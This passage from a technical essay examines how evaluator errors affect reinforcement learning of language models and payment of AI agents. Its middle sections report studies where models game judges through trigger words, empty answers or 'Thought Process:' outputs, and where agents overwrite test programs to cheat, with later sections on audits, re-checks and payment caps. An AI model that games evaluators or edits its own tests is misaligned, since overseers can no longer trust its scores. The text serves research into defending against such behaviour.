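An operator can account for that by scoring each forecast on the cost of the decision it leads to. Raeth and Ludwig explain that this is a proper scoring rule because an honest forecast leads to the choice with the lowest expected cost. But it isn't necessarily strictly proper. Like the earlier rule that gave a point for any forecast on the right side of 50%, it can give different forecasts the same score, so the operator learns little that would help with a different decision.

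### Training with random errors

In their model of training, Rad and colleagues assume that errors are random and depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. The direction of learning then depends on one number:

J = share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed

J is 0.7 for the judge that passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures. If J is positive, the model learns more slowly than with a perfect evaluator but eventually reaches the same accuracy. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point at zero when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs.

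How much the errors slow learning depends on how hard the task is. GRPO divides each score by the standard deviation σ of the scores in its group, so the average gap between the scaled scores of right and wrong answers is J/σ. When half the answers are right, this judge reduces the gap by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4. When only 5% are right, it reduces the gap by 64%, from 4.6 to 1.7. Most of the answers that pass on such a hard task are wrong, and they increase σ, which shrinks the gap.

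Slower learning still matters when the training budget is fixed. Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues' model solved 20.8% of test problems after training with a perfect evaluator. With J at 0.3 in both cases, the model solved 16.0% when the evaluator mostly erred by rejecting correct programs and 14.6% when it mostly erred by accepting wrong ones.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming problems and tested it on 90 others. During training, they reversed the test results of every attempt in randomly chosen groups. Without these errors, the average test reward was 0.890. It stayed within 0.01 of that when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about 0.02 at 30%, but fell substantially at 40%. The confidence intervals are wide; at 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 percentage points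 to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing the scores of a whole group of attempts is a mild error because it exactly reverses the group's training signal. With a 20% chance of reversal, the average signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one and still points in the right direction. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing the scores of individual attempts did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best reward was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups.

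They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best reward was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. They trained only one model with each judge. The two judges differ in how often they err and in which programs they misjudge, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

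### When the same answers are always wrong

An incorrect answer key gives the same wrong feedback on every attempt, unlike random errors, which vary from one attempt to the next. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined a mathematics dataset that earlier researchers had used to show that models can learn from entirely wrong answers. At least 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form of the correct answer.

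After removing these, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers only. The model scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and no better than after training that rewarded only the answer's format. When only 10% of the answers were wrong, the drop was about 1.5 points.

Naturally occurring errors in training data also did harm. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries. The five models they tested were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

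These results are compatible with those of Plesner and colleagues. Zhu and Kang took their wrong answers from a model's own mistakes, so training rewarded mistakes that the model was already inclined to make. The model's average reward was 149% higher on the wrong answers than on the correct ones. Random reversals give the model no such pattern to learn.

### Agents that learn to exploit errors

The most harmful errors are those an agent can trigger on purpose. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They knew every correct answer, so they could introduce one kind of evaluator error at a time and still measure true accuracy. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved after training.

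| Evaluator | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Also accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Also accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Also accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Also accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

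Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%. Accepting a random half of wrong answers therefore lowered the score by a few points, while accepting one word left a model almost unable to do the task. Repeating the main experiments with three random seeds gave the same pattern.

The words "Certainly" and "python" affect accuracy differently because of the behaviour that comes with each. A model can begin with "Certainly" and then solve the problem normally. It gets full reward whether or not the answer is right, so its accuracy stops improving but doesn't collapse. To use "python", the models began writing code and inventing its output, which led to wrong answers.

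Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average true advantage of responses that contain it. They tested various three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. For example, rewarding "reason step by" taught a model to repeat its instructions instead of answering. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage stopped progress partway. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared during training and did little harm.

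An error rate measured before training can therefore be misleading. Progress stopped when the evaluator accepted answers that were too high or too low by up to a certain amount. Accepting errors in only one direction made results worse, even though it covered half as many wrong answers, apparently because the model learned to err in that direction. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so it never encountered the evaluator error involving that word.

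False rejections are usually less dangerous, because a model gains nothing by triggering them. When the evaluator rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. This would still be a problem for users who read only English.

Real evaluators have exploitable errors too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a judge tended to accept responses that merely began like reasoning. By the end of training, 94.26% of the model's outputs contained only the words "Thought Process:". In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu, training collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

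Some agents can change the evaluator itself. Khalifa and colleagues trained models in an environment where they could overwrite the test program. Two of eight models learned to cheat this way without having seen examples of cheating. Two of six did so after learning from recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and their true performance then collapsed. In a similar setting, Wu and Tang saw one model cheat in 99.9% of its attempts, while it solved only 1.2% of the problems honestly.

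Exploitation changes the formula at the start of this section. If an agent learns to get all its failures accepted, while the judge still rejects 10% of its successes, its average score becomes 0.9p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.1p. The score falls slightly as p, the agent's true success rate, rises. A payment rule that was fair when the operator tested the judge would then pay the agent for its failures.

### Auditing the judge

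If the operator knows the judge's error rates, the formula works in reverse:

true success rate = (score − false-pass rate)/(true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

The agent that scored 0.62 has a corrected rate of (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.6. The agent that scored 0.65 has a corrected rate of (0.65 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.5, which restores the right order. But this works only if the operator estimates the error rates for each agent separately. Using the first agent's error rates for both would give the second a corrected rate of 0.64, which is higher than the first agent's 0.6.

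Auditing means having a person, or a more reliable and expensive evaluator, check a sample of runs. If the sample is random, the operator can correct the judge's average score without using its error rates. They take the judge's average over all runs and add the average of the audit score minus the judge's score on the audited runs. This is a simple form of the doubly robust estimate, and it is correct on average even when the judge's errors depend on what a run contains.

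Suppose the operator audits 200 runs by each agent and has judge scores for many more. The standard error of the difference between the two agents is then 0.043, so the true difference of 0.10 is a little more than two standard errors. The standard error would be 0.050 if the operator used only the audits, and 0.067 if the operator used them to estimate error rates for the formula above. At 15 minutes each, the 400 audits take 100 hours, and halving the standard error would take 400 hours.

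Cai and colleagues use the formula to correct individual scores in training. With this judge, a pass counts as (1 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1.14 and a failure as (0 − 0.2)/0.7 = −0.29. On average, a successful run then gets 1 and a failed run gets 0. The correction roughly doubles the variance of the scores, and would multiply the variance by 100 if J were 0.1. GRPO's own rescaling would cancel the correction, so Cai and colleagues apply it afterwards.

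Their second method avoids dividing by J and needs only the rate at which the evaluator rejects correct answers. They estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, with about 10% of rejections checked, this method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the evaluator wrongly rejected certain formats. With ordinary evaluators, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang found that the same correction did not help with wrong answer keys, even when they supplied the true error rates.

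Improving the evaluator may be cheaper. Gupta and Joshi cite two systems that use a language model as a second check. One uses it only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer, which raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. The other added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. Rajan used an automated process to repair 9 of 11 programming tasks with exploitable tests, for a total of $3.60.

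Adding judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. In a study by Kohli, nine leading language models together carried about as much information as two independent judges.

### Random re-checks

The operator can also re-check accepted runs at random, without telling the agent which ones. In the earlier example of an agent that could edit the failing test, honest work succeeded 60% of the time. Suppose a pass earns 1, and an agent caught editing earns nothing and pays a penalty L. If the operator re-checks a share a of passes, editing earns (1 − a) − aL on average, which is less than 0.6 when

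a(1 + L) > 0.4

Without a penalty, the operator has to re-check more than 40% of passes. With a penalty of 3, more than 10% is enough.

A larger penalty reduces the number of re-checks needed but not the harm from false accusations. If 5% of re-checks on honest passes produce a false accusation, honest agents lose an average of 0.02 per pass with either penalty. With the larger penalty, fewer of them lose anything, but each one that does loses four times as much.

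Egashira and colleagues tested a similar remedy by sometimes using a perfect evaluator in training. Using it at one step in ten restored most of the progress lost to errors like accepting "Certainly". For "python", the model still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the perfect evaluator at every second step. Even then, models usually kept using the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. If the perfect evaluator were withdrawn, nothing would keep the reasoning correct.

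In a separate experiment, "python" earned its false pass only some of the time. When it passed 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models didn't exploit the error at all. Re-checking a random half of accepted answers with a perfect evaluator would have the same effect as the 50% rate, but only if running that evaluator so often is affordable.

The operator can also repair errors that agents have discovered. Li, Wu and Liu retrained their judge on the texts that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses that false passes had caused. A new search still found texts that fooled the retrained judge between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false passes during training, each on one task or a few models.

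Re-checks are also useful for agents that lost a contract because of a low score. If the operator gives these agents a small random share of tasks, their scores can recover from bad luck. If the low scores were right, however, those tasks will succeed less often.

### Delaying or capping payment

Some errors become apparent only later. Suppose the client waits a month before paying, and half of the wrongly accepted fixes fail in that time. The first agent's average payment falls from 0.62 to 0.58, and the second's falls from 0.65 to 0.55, so the better agent again earns more. If the client held back only half of the payment, both agents would average 0.60.

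Delay lets unrelated changes affect the result, and it costs the agents' owners money while they wait. Delayed rewards are also hard to use in training, because a reward that arrives a month later applies to a version of the model that has since changed. In such cases the client could use delayed results to audit the judge instead.

A cap on payments limits how much one scoring error can cost the client. Suppose a client pays each of the ten agents, with no cap, £1,000 for every 0.1 that it scores above average, and nothing if it scores below. The top scorer gets about £4,700 for an expected contribution worth £500. The client also overpays the other agents on average, because errors can raise a payment but can't push it below zero. It pays an average of about £1,220 per agent with these noisy scores, compared with £400 if the scores were perfect.

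A cap of £2,000 reduces the average payment to about £750. Only about 2% of agents deserve more than the cap, but they have no reason under it to improve further. The cap also doesn't stop an agent from repeatedly exploiting small evaluator errors. An agent that can get a worthless run accepted for £10 will earn more by submitting more runs, unless the client also limits the total payment.
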